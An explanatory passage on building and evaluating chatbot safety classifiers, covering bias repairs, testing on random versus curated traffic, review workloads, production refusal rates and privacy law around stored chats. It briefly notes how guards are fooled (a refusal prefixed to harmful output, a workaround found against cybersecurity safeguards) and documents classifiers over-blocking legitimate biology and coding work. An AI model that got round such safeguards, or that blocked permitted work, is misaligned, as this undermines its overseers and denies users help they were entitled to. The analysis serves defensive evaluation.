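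On ToxicChat's real messages, the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 5.3% of safe messages and the one trained on ToxicChat flagged 1.4%. The WildGuardMix version also missed fewer toxic messages, as expected from a guard whose training set was about half harmful. Raising its threshold might therefore remove part of the difference in false flags, but it would not remove false flags on safe messages that the guard scores as high as harmful ones.

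### Repairs and what they leave behind

Developers usually fix over-blocking by adding hard negatives, such as questions about killing a computer program. But if they wrote nearly all the safe examples with alarming words for this purpose, the classifier learns to associate those words with harm too weakly instead of too strongly. The earlier training set, in which 75% of safe messages sounded alarming, had this fault.

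Wiegand and colleagues suggest randomly sampling more texts that contain the suspect word, which avoids choosing the label in advance. In the football example, adding 1,000 random messages that mention football would add about five harmful ones and lower the one-word score from 0.33 to 0.04. This removes most of the error, though the score is still eight times too high. They also suggest limiting the number of posts per author. Both steps take little effort, but the first works only for words already identified as suspect, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that their dataset has more biased words than the four obvious ones.

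Paired examples go further by changing only the part that should decide the label. In the OpenAI templates mentioned earlier, "[subject] is selfish" is hateful when the subject is a group of people and safe when it is an object, such as a "black blanket". Insults and words like "black" appear under both labels, so the classifier has to learn that the combination matters.

The 69,000 curated examples raised average precision for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but with domain adversarial training, the score was 0.491 without them and 0.476 with them. The team did not report results for a version trained with labelled production texts and no curated examples, so readers can't tell how much the curated examples still helped once those texts were added.

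Average precision also doesn't show whether the original bias is gone. Markov and colleagues say that they could not fully eliminate it, and that "gay" could still raise a text's hate score and "her" its sexual score. Templates can also introduce a false cue. OpenAI's policy allows people to quote hateful statements to comment on them, but a classifier that has only seen groups and insults together in hateful sentences may flag the quotation.

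The equivalent fix for the refusal shortcut is to make safe responses more varied. Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 generated responses that offer other help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere, as well as some that refuse directly. Refusals lowered the scores of the two guards trained on this data or a version of it by only 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points more than the control sentences did. These guards also differ from WildGuard in their base models and the rest of their training data, so the added responses may not explain the whole difference.

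Developers could also add the missing combination, responses that refuse and then comply. The 114 examples in GR-Train were evidently too few to prevent the problem. Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of each finished model that produced the shortcut and switched them off, instead of training a guard on more such examples. Across seven guards, this cut the average loss after an added refusal from 16.4% to 3.4%, while lowering F1 on unaltered responses by only 0.3 points. WildGuard's loss fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but the smaller GuardReasoner still lost 11.7%.

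The repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of a response, and on two other datasets. But the researchers used the same three refusals to find the faulty parts and to test the result, so the repair might not work on refusals worded differently.

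## Testing a classifier on data that resembles real traffic

Testing a classifier on a random sample of real texts is the most direct way to find out how it will perform in use. Few developers publish such tests, because a random sample contains so few harmful texts. Two studies of hate speech on Twitter ran these tests and found that average precision was far lower than on selected examples. Much of that drop occurs because hate speech is rare in a random sample, but some of it comes from mistakes that better training could fix.

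### Scores on random and selected tweets

Tonneau and colleagues used HateDay, their random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, to test publicly available classifiers in eight languages and four countries. They included up to five popular open models for each, the Perspective service, and two small general-purpose language models. They also ran the models on a large collection of academic hate-speech datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known weaknesses. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on HateDay.

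The 9.4% is an average over good and bad models. The two language models labeled each tweet "hateful" or "non-hateful" three times, which allowed only four possible scores and made their rankings coarse. Taking the best model for each of the twelve samples raises the average to about 20%, with individual samples ranging from 6.5% for Turkish to 42.9% for India.

For the Nigerian dataset NaijaHate, Tonneau and colleagues tested each model on three sets: tweets held back from the training data, the pooled high-scoring tweets described earlier, and the random sample of 30,000. The best models scored between 83% and 90% on the first two sets and 34% on the random sample. The table compares the team's own model, NaijaXLM-T, with the worst model the team trained.

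| Test set | Share hateful | NaijaXLM-T | mDeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 28% | 83.4% | 29.2% |
| Pooled high scores | 50% | 89.3% | 49.6% |
| Random tweets | 0.16% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

The random sample held only 49 hateful tweets, so its scores are imprecise, but a later result supports them. The open model the team released from this project scored 30.9% on HateDay's Nigerian sample, a separate set of 20,000 tweets.

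### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set. In the last column of the table, mDeBERTaV3's three scores almost exactly match the three hateful shares, so it evidently learned nothing. A reader who didn't know those shares might take its 49.6% score as a sign that it partly works.

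A score of 33.7% on random tweets is about 200 times what guessing would achieve, while 89.3% on the pooled set is less than twice what guessing would achieve. These multiples aren't a fair comparison either, because no classifier can score more than twice as high as guessing on a set that is half hateful. It would be better to estimate how the enriched scores would change if only the prevalence changed.

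Suppose the scores of hateful tweets and of other tweets each follow a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the curves determines recall at every false positive rate, and the distance and prevalence together determine average precision. For an average precision of 83.4% on a set that is 28% hateful, the curves must be about 1.95 standard deviations apart. At the same distance and a prevalence of 0.16%, average precision would be about 8%. The same calculation starting from the pooled set gives about 4%.

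NaijaXLM-T actually scored 33.7%. The calculation is rough because real scores don't follow bell curves and the result depends heavily on the extreme ends. Still, lower prevalence alone would have reduced the score by more than it fell. The model separated hateful tweets from random ones much better than from the other tweets in the enriched sets. This makes sense because the team had found those other tweets with hate keywords and classifier scores, so they often resembled hate, unlike most random tweets.

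HateDay shows the same pattern for English. An open model called bertweet-hate-speech had an average precision of 38.2% on the academic datasets, where Tonneau and colleagues put the hateful share at 31%, and 82.2% on HateCheck, where about two thirds of the English cases are hateful. Because 0.4% of English tweets are hateful, either score would predict an average precision of about 1% or less on them, but the model scored 9.0%.

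Both papers conclude that traditional test sets overestimate real-world performance. They do if someone uses an average precision of 85% on such a set to predict what a moderation queue will look like. But the gap doesn't mean that the classifiers are worse at recognising hate in real tweets. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that it may arise because hate is rare in real tweets.

Results on curated data can also lead to choosing the wrong classifier. In Spanish, the open model robertuito-hate-speech scored 72.6% on the academic data and Perspective scored 50.9%, but on HateDay Perspective scored 34.1% and robertuito-hate-speech 8.2%. When hate speech is rare, the score depends more on the top-ranked texts, and this alone can reverse the order of two models. The academic data also combines all the public Spanish datasets that could be found, so it may include texts that robertuito-hate-speech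 was trained on. In NaijaHate, where most of the models shared the same training data, their order stayed fairly stable across the three test sets.

### Mistakes that better training could fix

On HateDay, no model reached both 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country. Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that the models misclassified.

The most common problem was tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that had nothing to do with the target's identity. They made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In the samples for English, Arabic, Portuguese, Kenya and the United States, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. This is partly because offensive tweets are several times as common as hateful ones. But the models also clearly rank them too high, perhaps because both kinds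 use the same swear words. A developer could add offensive tweets to the training set as hard negatives.

Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech to criticise it. Others were replies that may have been hateful but made no sense without the tweet they answered. More training examples won't help with these replies unless the classifier is also given the conversation.

The team also examined hateful tweets that the best model did not score in the top 1%. Political hate was over-represented among them in ten of the twelve samples, and religious hate was under-represented in ten. Academic datasets contain less political hate and more religious hate than real tweets do. Models performed better where the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. This suggests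 that developers should choose new examples to match the kinds of harm found in a random sample of their traffic.

The correlation rests on only twelve samples, however, and average precision also rises with prevalence. India had the highest average precision (42.9%) and the most hate (1.7%), compared with 12.3% and 0.5% for the United States. By the bell-curve calculation, the American score would be about 27% if American tweets contained as much hate as Indian ones. Prevalence could therefore explain about half of the gap, leaving less for the choice of targets to explain.

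### From scores to workload

An average precision of 34% doesn't tell a manager how many moderators to hire. The useful figure is the share of traffic that people must read to find a given share of the harm. The number of flagged texts is the number of correct flags divided by precision, and the number of correct flags is recall times the number of harmful texts. Dividing by total traffic gives

share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

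Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets on Nigerian Twitter would catch 60% of hateful ones. With about 920,000 tweets a day, moderators would review about 9,200 a day. Reviewing 10% would catch 76%.

The second step yields very few additional hateful tweets for the number of reviews it requires. At a prevalence of 0.16%, Nigerians post about 1,500 hateful tweets a day. Moderators would find about 900 of them in the first 9,200 tweets they review, or one in every ten reviewed. In the next 82,800, they would find about 240 more, or one in roughly 350. If they read tweets at random, they would find one in about 600, so the classifier helps little by that point.

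These figures are imprecise because the sample has only 49 tweets. The difference between 60% and 76% comes from about eight tweets, and the true recall at 1% could be from roughly 45% to 72%.

HateDay's estimates are less encouraging. Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hate in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets. The same 10% would catch only 40% of the hate in Turkish. The number of reviews depends on the size of the community:

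| Stream | Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed at 1,000 tweets each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Twitter | 1% | 9,200 | 9 |
| Kenyan Twitter | 10% | 19,300 | 19 |
| English-language Twitter | 10% | 5.1 million | 5,100 |

The figure of 1,000 tweets per reviewer is only illustrative, but employing a few thousand people to read abusive tweets every day would be expensive and hard on them. Platforms can probably do better than these estimates, because they have private models, users' histories and user reports. They may also care more about views than posts, since removing one widely shared tweet may prevent more exposure than removing a hundred that few people see. The researchers had no data on views.

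### Setting a threshold from a budget or a limit on false flags

An operator with human reviewers can set the threshold according to how many texts the reviewers can read. If nine people can review 9,200 of 920,000 tweets, the threshold is the score that 1% of random traffic exceeds. The operator can find this score by scoring unlabelled messages and ranking them.

A fixed threshold produces a longer review queue whenever traffic grows or a news event makes people angrier. An operator can instead have reviewers start with the highest-scoring queries and work down until they reach a daily limit. This keeps the workload constant but lets recall fall on the days with the most harmful queries.

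The review budget also limits recall, so low recall at a small budget doesn't always mean the classifier is poor. A team that reviews 1% of traffic when 1.7% is hateful, as in HateDay's Indian sample, can find at most 59% of the hate even with a perfect classifier.

When software blocks messages without human review, the operator usually starts from a maximum false positive rate. Almost all random traffic is safe, so the share of it that the classifier flags approximates the false positive rate, and the operator doesn't need labels.

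The operator needs a lot of messages. With a limit of 0.1%, ten out of 10,000 messages score above the threshold, and the true flag rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 messages, the range narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how well the classifiers blocked jailbreaks. Fixing the refusal rate first makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more conversations.

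Two systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production queries. The classifiers detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the rates may differ because WildChat's users ask about these topics more often. Public conversations are a reasonable starting point for developers with no traffic, but they need to reset the threshold after launch.

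### What Anthropic reports from production

A company can measure a flag rate safely with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but doesn't act on it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting on 1 December 2025. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000.

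| System | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| First version, as originally reported | 0.38 points added | Queries refused |
| First design, rebuilt with a threshold set on WildChat | 0.073% | Queries refused |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | Queries refused |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | Queries refused |
| Two-stage system with a cheaper first check, December 2025 | 0.050% | Queries flagged |
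| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions affected |

Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when the researchers rebuilt it, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the new architecture, such as a different threshold or better training data. The 0.38-point increase was also uncertain. In the original test, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers did not raise the refusal rate on production traffic by a statistically significant amount.

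The last row comes from the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. When its classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each session has ten messages and flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of messages. That is up to ten times the earlier 0.05%, though the new safeguards cover more subjects, including cybersecurity.

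Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's classifiers, which deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging.

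Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The team had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from those rules, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. The company gave no absolute rate before or after, so users can't tell how often the switches still happen.

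Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. It defined false positives there as uses that the classifier isn't meant to block, so blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question counts as correct if the policy restricts virology. A classifier can therefore have a low false positive rate and still block a lot of legitimate work.

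An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to what any one kind of user will experience. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that the system switched models at different rates on different benchmarks, reaching 100% on ProgramBench. Someone whose daily work resembles that benchmark would have a very different experience from the average customer. Operators should measure flag rates both overall and separately for the groups most likely to trigger a classifier, such as biologists and security engineers.

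### Why developers also use deliberately hard tests

Random samples of traffic provide little information about rare harms. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, finding 1,000 such messages would require randomly sampling about ten million. Many of the 1,000 would be easy cases that the chatbot already handles well, so they would reveal few of its remaining faults.

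OpenAI built tests for ChatGPT from conversations it had selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. It used more than 1,000 conversations for each of three subjects: severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The tests grade ChatGPT's replies, not a classifier's flags, but both kinds of testing face the problem of measuring rare failures. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

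The company also estimated how much the same update reduced undesired responses in real use, which allows a rare comparison with the reductions on hard tests. The hard-test reductions can be calculated from the company's published scores.

| Subject | Undesired responses on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73%; 8% | 89% | 65% |
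| Self-harm and suicide | 23%; 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%; 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The hard tests correctly showed a large improvement in all three subjects. In two of them, the improvement was larger than in OpenAI's production estimates, and in the third it was about the same. The difference may come from how developers select hard cases. If they keep conversations because the current model failed on them, some of those failures will have been due to chance, and the next model will do better on them even if it is no better overall. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used to select the cases.

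A hard test is good at detecting change because it produces many errors. If a chatbot failed on 1% of typical conversations about suicide, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten failures, and a drop to five could easily be chance. In OpenAI's hard test, failures fell from 230 to 90, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Developers should test a classifier on both random traffic and a larger set enriched with harmful examples. They can measure the false positive rate on the random traffic, which contains many safe texts in realistic proportions, and recall on the enriched set, as long as its harmful examples resemble real ones. They can then combine the two rates with an estimate of prevalence to calculate precision in use. The recall measurement is the weakest part of this method, because searches for harmful examples mostly turn up kinds of harm that people already knew how to look for.

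### Reading comparisons of guard models

Most published comparisons of guard models use mixtures of safe and unsafe prompts that no service would receive. In *TRACE*, for example, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. They took the safe prompts from WildChat and the unsafe ones from S-Eval, a collection in which harmful requests are rewritten using ten attack strategies.

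PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts, 91.2%. It wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. The same rates give very different results as unsafe prompts become rarer:

| Share unsafe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (*TRACE*) | 93% | 92% |
| 7% | 43% | 58% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

An operator could raise the threshold to flag fewer prompts, but the published scores don't show how much recall would fall. The real false positive rate could also differ from 9.1%. *TRACE* uses only WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had labelled safe, which excludes many harmless prompts that an automatic tool would flag because they sound alarming. Because the safe and unsafe prompts come from different collections, a guard could also score well by treating an attack's strange formatting as a sign of harm.

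Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards on 1,699 prompts from WildGuardMix's test set, 5,083 real messages from ToxicChat and the 450 prompts in XSTest. The company did this in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those tested, but says its analysis was independent. The headline score averages the three F1 scores with equal weight so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate, which means one XSTest prompt counts as much as about 11 real messages.

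A guard's average F1 across these sets depends on the share of harmful prompts in each set as well as on how good the guard is. The same guard, catching 90% of harmful prompts and flagging 5% of safe ones, would have an F1 of about 70% on ToxicChat, where 7% of messages are toxic, and 92% on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe. Artificial Analysis also shows recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts allowed) for each dataset, which are more useful. Specificity on ToxicChat is the closest to what ordinary users would experience, while specificity on XSTest measures how well a guard handles harmless questions that contain alarming words.

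The same guard can err in opposite directions in different comparisons. In *Safety-Flag*, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, while Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too many safe prompts. ShieldGemma scores a text against a written guideline, so a tester's choice of guideline and threshold may matter as much as the model. Artificial Analysis wrote its own guideline for ShieldGemma, which was broader than the four categories the model was built for.

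These comparisons can still narrow the choice. All the guards in a comparison are tested on the same prompts, so one that both misses more and wrongly flags more than another is probably worse for similar uses. An operator can then run the two or three best guards on 10,000 random messages from its own traffic and count how many each one flags. Without any labelling, this would show, for example, that one guard flags 900 messages and another flags 50.

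## Collecting users' text: consent, privacy and law

An operator who tests guard models on 10,000 random user messages is using text that people mostly typed without expecting anyone else to read it. Training depends on such messages even more than testing does. OpenAI's 2022 self-harm classifier was nearly useless until the team added labelled production text, and some of the most useful examples probably came from people in real distress. In other categories, the texts most worth labelling include sexual confessions, threats, and accusations against named people. Developers who get better at finding these texts also gather more of them in one place.

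### What users agreed to

ToxicChat's messages came from the Vicuna demo, where visitors could read a notice that the service collected their dialogue and might distribute it under a Creative Commons licence. That licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the source. Lin and colleagues got permission for their study from the Vicuna team. They labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, because the text could contain personal details, and removed by hand all those they could identify. But they ran messages through OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, which they considered benign, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed. The notice arguably covered this, since it allowed distribution to anyone, though few visitors would have expected it.

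WildChat's users had to give consent on two screens. According to Zhao and colleagues, the first covered the collection of messages and technical details about the user's device, their use for research and product development, and sharing with third parties. The second asked only about publication. Two consent screens are much clearer than a notice, but the terms let the team keep data for as long as necessary, with no end date. Users also had no accounts, so anyone who later wanted a conversation removed would struggle to prove it was theirs. Users got free access to GPT-4 in return for clicking "OK", at a time when OpenAI charged for it.

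Yan and colleagues criticise this approach as "forced" sharing. For ShareChat, they collected links that users had already made public, and a university ethics board approved this method. But someone who makes a link to show a friend an answer hasn't agreed to join a research dataset, and some people don't realise how public a link can be. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared chats, because users were exposing private conversations by accident. Deleting a link doesn't remove copies that researchers have already made.

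Company logs are far larger than any of these datasets, and their legal basis is usually a privacy policy that users accepted when they signed up.

### Where consent runs out

A person may accept a policy to get help with homework, then write about suicide six months later. The chatbot may also contradict the policy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a court filing by the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department. When users of the companion service Character.AI asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot answered that it would share nothing without their explicit permission, but the company's written policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by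 two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me". A user in distress is more likely to rely on that promise than on a policy accepted months earlier.

Children often can't give valid consent. Where a company relies on consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a child must be at least 16 to give it for an online service, though countries can lower that age to as low as 13. In the United States, companies need a parent's permission to collect personal information online from children under 13. The operator of a service without accounts, like WildChat's, can't reliably tell which users are children.

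Consent protects third parties least. For example, a user might write that her former husband, a teacher at a named school, hits their daughter. She can agree to the use of her own words, but the husband and daughter never saw a notice, and the message may be the most damaging text about either of them. The GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtain from somebody else, but it makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, as contacting everyone mentioned in a million chats surely would. In practice, these people depend on the developer to remove their names.

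### What the companies keep

The table gives the main terms for consumer accounts at the three largest US chatbot companies as of late 2025. The companies revise these terms often, and business customers usually have contracts that rule out training on their data.

| Company | Training on chats | Human review | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Authorised staff and contractors, for example to investigate abuse | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons, with no fixed limit |
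| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on | Safety staff, when enforcing the usage policy | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns activity off | Trained reviewers, including contractors, read a sample | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with activity off | Up to three years once reviewed, even if the user deletes them |

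Even if a user opts out of training, Anthropic's terms allow the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its policy. These are the texts a moderation developer wants most. A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order stayed in force for several months.

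Keeping flagged texts longer changes the mix of what a company has in storage. Take the classifier from the first worked example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, on a service that receives a million messages a day, 0.1% of them harmful. Suppose the service deletes ordinary messages after 30 days and flagged ones after two years. Once it has run for two years, its store looks like this:

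| | Received per day | Kept for | In the store | Harmful messages in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 989,110 | 30 days | 29.7 million | 3,000 |
| Flagged | 10,890 | 730 days | 7.9 million | 657,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 37.6 million | 660,000 |

Harmful messages make up 1.8% of the store but 0.1% of the traffic, so the retention rule alone has increased their share about 18 times. A developer who samples from the store at random will overestimate prevalence unless they weight each unflagged message about 24 times as heavily as a flagged one.

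The rule also worsens the feedback problem for anyone who retrains on stored data. The classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, but the missed messages make up only 0.5% of the harmful messages in the store because the service deletes them within a month.

Most of the privacy loss falls on people who did nothing wrong. About 7.3 million of the 7.9 million flagged messages are safe, and the service keeps them for two years only because the classifier wrongly flagged them. If a leak is equally likely on any day, a flagged message is 24 times as likely as an unflagged one to be in the store when it happens, so reducing false positives protects privacy as well as convenience. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless messages in one dialect twice as often as in another, the service will also keep twice the share of that dialect's harmless messages for the longer period.

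### Sensitive data under European law

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data about certain topics, including health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, unless one of its exceptions applies. A set of messages labelled for suicide risk is health data. The label itself is very likely health data too, because it records a judgement about an identifiable person's state of mind.

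In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects a body of data together and can't separate the sensitive items at that point, the prohibition covers all of it, even if only one item is sensitive. The chat logs of any popular service contain many sensitive items.

The exceptions are hard to apply to moderation data. Users can give explicit consent, but those who send harmful messages have little reason to. Another exception covers data that someone has "manifestly made public", but the court applies it only if the person clearly intended to reach the general public. Some of ShareChat's links may pass that test and others probably wouldn't. Research and substantial public interest can also justify processing, but only under an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A company's legitimate interest in safety may satisfy the GDPR's general requirement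 for a legal basis, but it doesn't lift the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, share it with nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

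This provision is of limited use for moderation classifiers. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and an ordinary chatbot guard usually falls outside it. The purpose must also be to address bias, which would include measuring whether a classifier wrongly flags posts about Islam but not collecting more suicidal messages to raise recall.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and the member states took up in 2026. One would extend the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing to AI systems that are not high-risk, which would let developers of guard models test for the dialect and religion problems described earlier. Another would add an exception to the GDPR for sensitive data that remains in an AI training set despite efforts to keep it out, so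 it would do little for a developer who deliberately searches for crisis messages.

### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess images or videos of child sexual abuse, and it has no general exemption for AI developers. Online services must report any such material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024 they have also had to preserve what they report for a year, and they may keep it longer only to combat child exploitation. The law also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children, so developers can't avoid it by generating artificial examples.

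Developers have three lawful ways to detect such images:

- They can use hash-matching, which requires only short codes computed from the illegal files, not the files themselves. This finds only copies of material that somebody has already identified.
- They can work with an organisation that has legal authority to hold the material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reports.
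- They can train one classifier on lawful adult sexual images and another to estimate age from ordinary photographs, then flag images that trigger both.

The last method avoids illegal data but is less accurate. Requiring two classifiers to agree lowers recall. Neither classifier is trained on real examples of the target material, and young-looking adults will cause false positives.

The US federal definition of child sexual abuse material covers visual depictions, so a developer in the US can usually hold written examples, though obscenity law still applies to some of them. OpenAI's 2022 classifier had a category for sexual text involving minors. Canada's definition includes some written material, so a text dataset that is lawful to hold in the US can be a crime to hold in Canada.

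### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little control users have over their text once a company has stored it. The service's owner filed in October 2026, and users' conversations were among the assets. According to the US Trustee's filing, the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, describes chats about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some of them with characters that presented themselves as psychologists or doctors.

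US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer when the case began. The court can allow a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had the chance to advise it, so the policy's wording on the filing date matters a lot. Smalley reports that Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked the company to document what earlier versions had promised and how it had told users about the changes. By mid-November the states had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

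On 16 November Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the buyer was formed the day before its bid. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent and shielding the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks would lapse at closing, and the buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety after that.

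A week later, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It covered chats, internet addresses and other personal data. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell it again.

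According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), a blog post that summarises California's statement, the data included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company that scores people for signs of suicide or abuse creates new sensitive records, which a later owner can acquire along with the chats.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data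 buyer. The court still has to approve both deals, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors answers one of the strongest objections, but only for children whom Character.AI knows to be children. The announcement gives adults no choice about the transfer, only the buyer's general commitment to high privacy standards. It also leaves open what happens to anything the models learned from minors' chats. Jones argues that the court should find out how the company built its models before letting anyone buy them, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data. US regulators have acted on that reasoning before. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

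### Safeguards and what they cost

**Masking personal details** is the most common protection, and it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. OpenAI masked personal information in its traffic before labelling it, so the large gains from production data in 2022 came from masked text. Masking probably reduces accuracy more for harassment, because a placeholder hides whether a message is about a private person, a politician or a fictional character. If a developer masks harmful examples from traffic but takes safe ones from an unmasked public source, a classifier can also learn to treat placeholders as a sign of harm.

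Masking still leaves many personal details in place, though. If a tool finds 95% of them, a chat containing ten has a 40% chance of keeping at least one. Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio and other software to mask WildChat, and they name ten languages that the process covered. The dataset contains 68 languages, but six of those ten account for 85% of the messages. ShareChat's team also used Presidio, then had a language model audit the results and people review them. A privacy analyst quoted by Smalley warns that months of detailed chats can identify a person even without names.

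A longer record of a user's conversations can reveal more about them. One WildChat conversation might mention a rare illness, another a home town and a third a job. Zhao and colleagues published scrambled versions of users' internet addresses along with browser information. They consider it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual, but acknowledge that researchers could use this data to link conversations by the same user.

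Removing the codes that link prompts to users would protect people better but make the dataset less useful for research. Without the codes, nobody could have discovered how few users sent the thousands of copies of one popular jailbreak. Developers also need codes like these to keep one person's near-identical prompts from ending up in both the training and test sets. One compromise is to split the data by user, then delete the codes before release.

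**Withholding the test set** doesn't reduce the data available for training. It keeps the most sensitive examples private and stops other developers from training on them, which would make later scores meaningless. However, outsiders can't check the published results or look for labelling errors. An independent evaluator can solve part of that problem by running other people's classifiers on the hidden texts and returning only the scores, though somebody still has to hold the texts.

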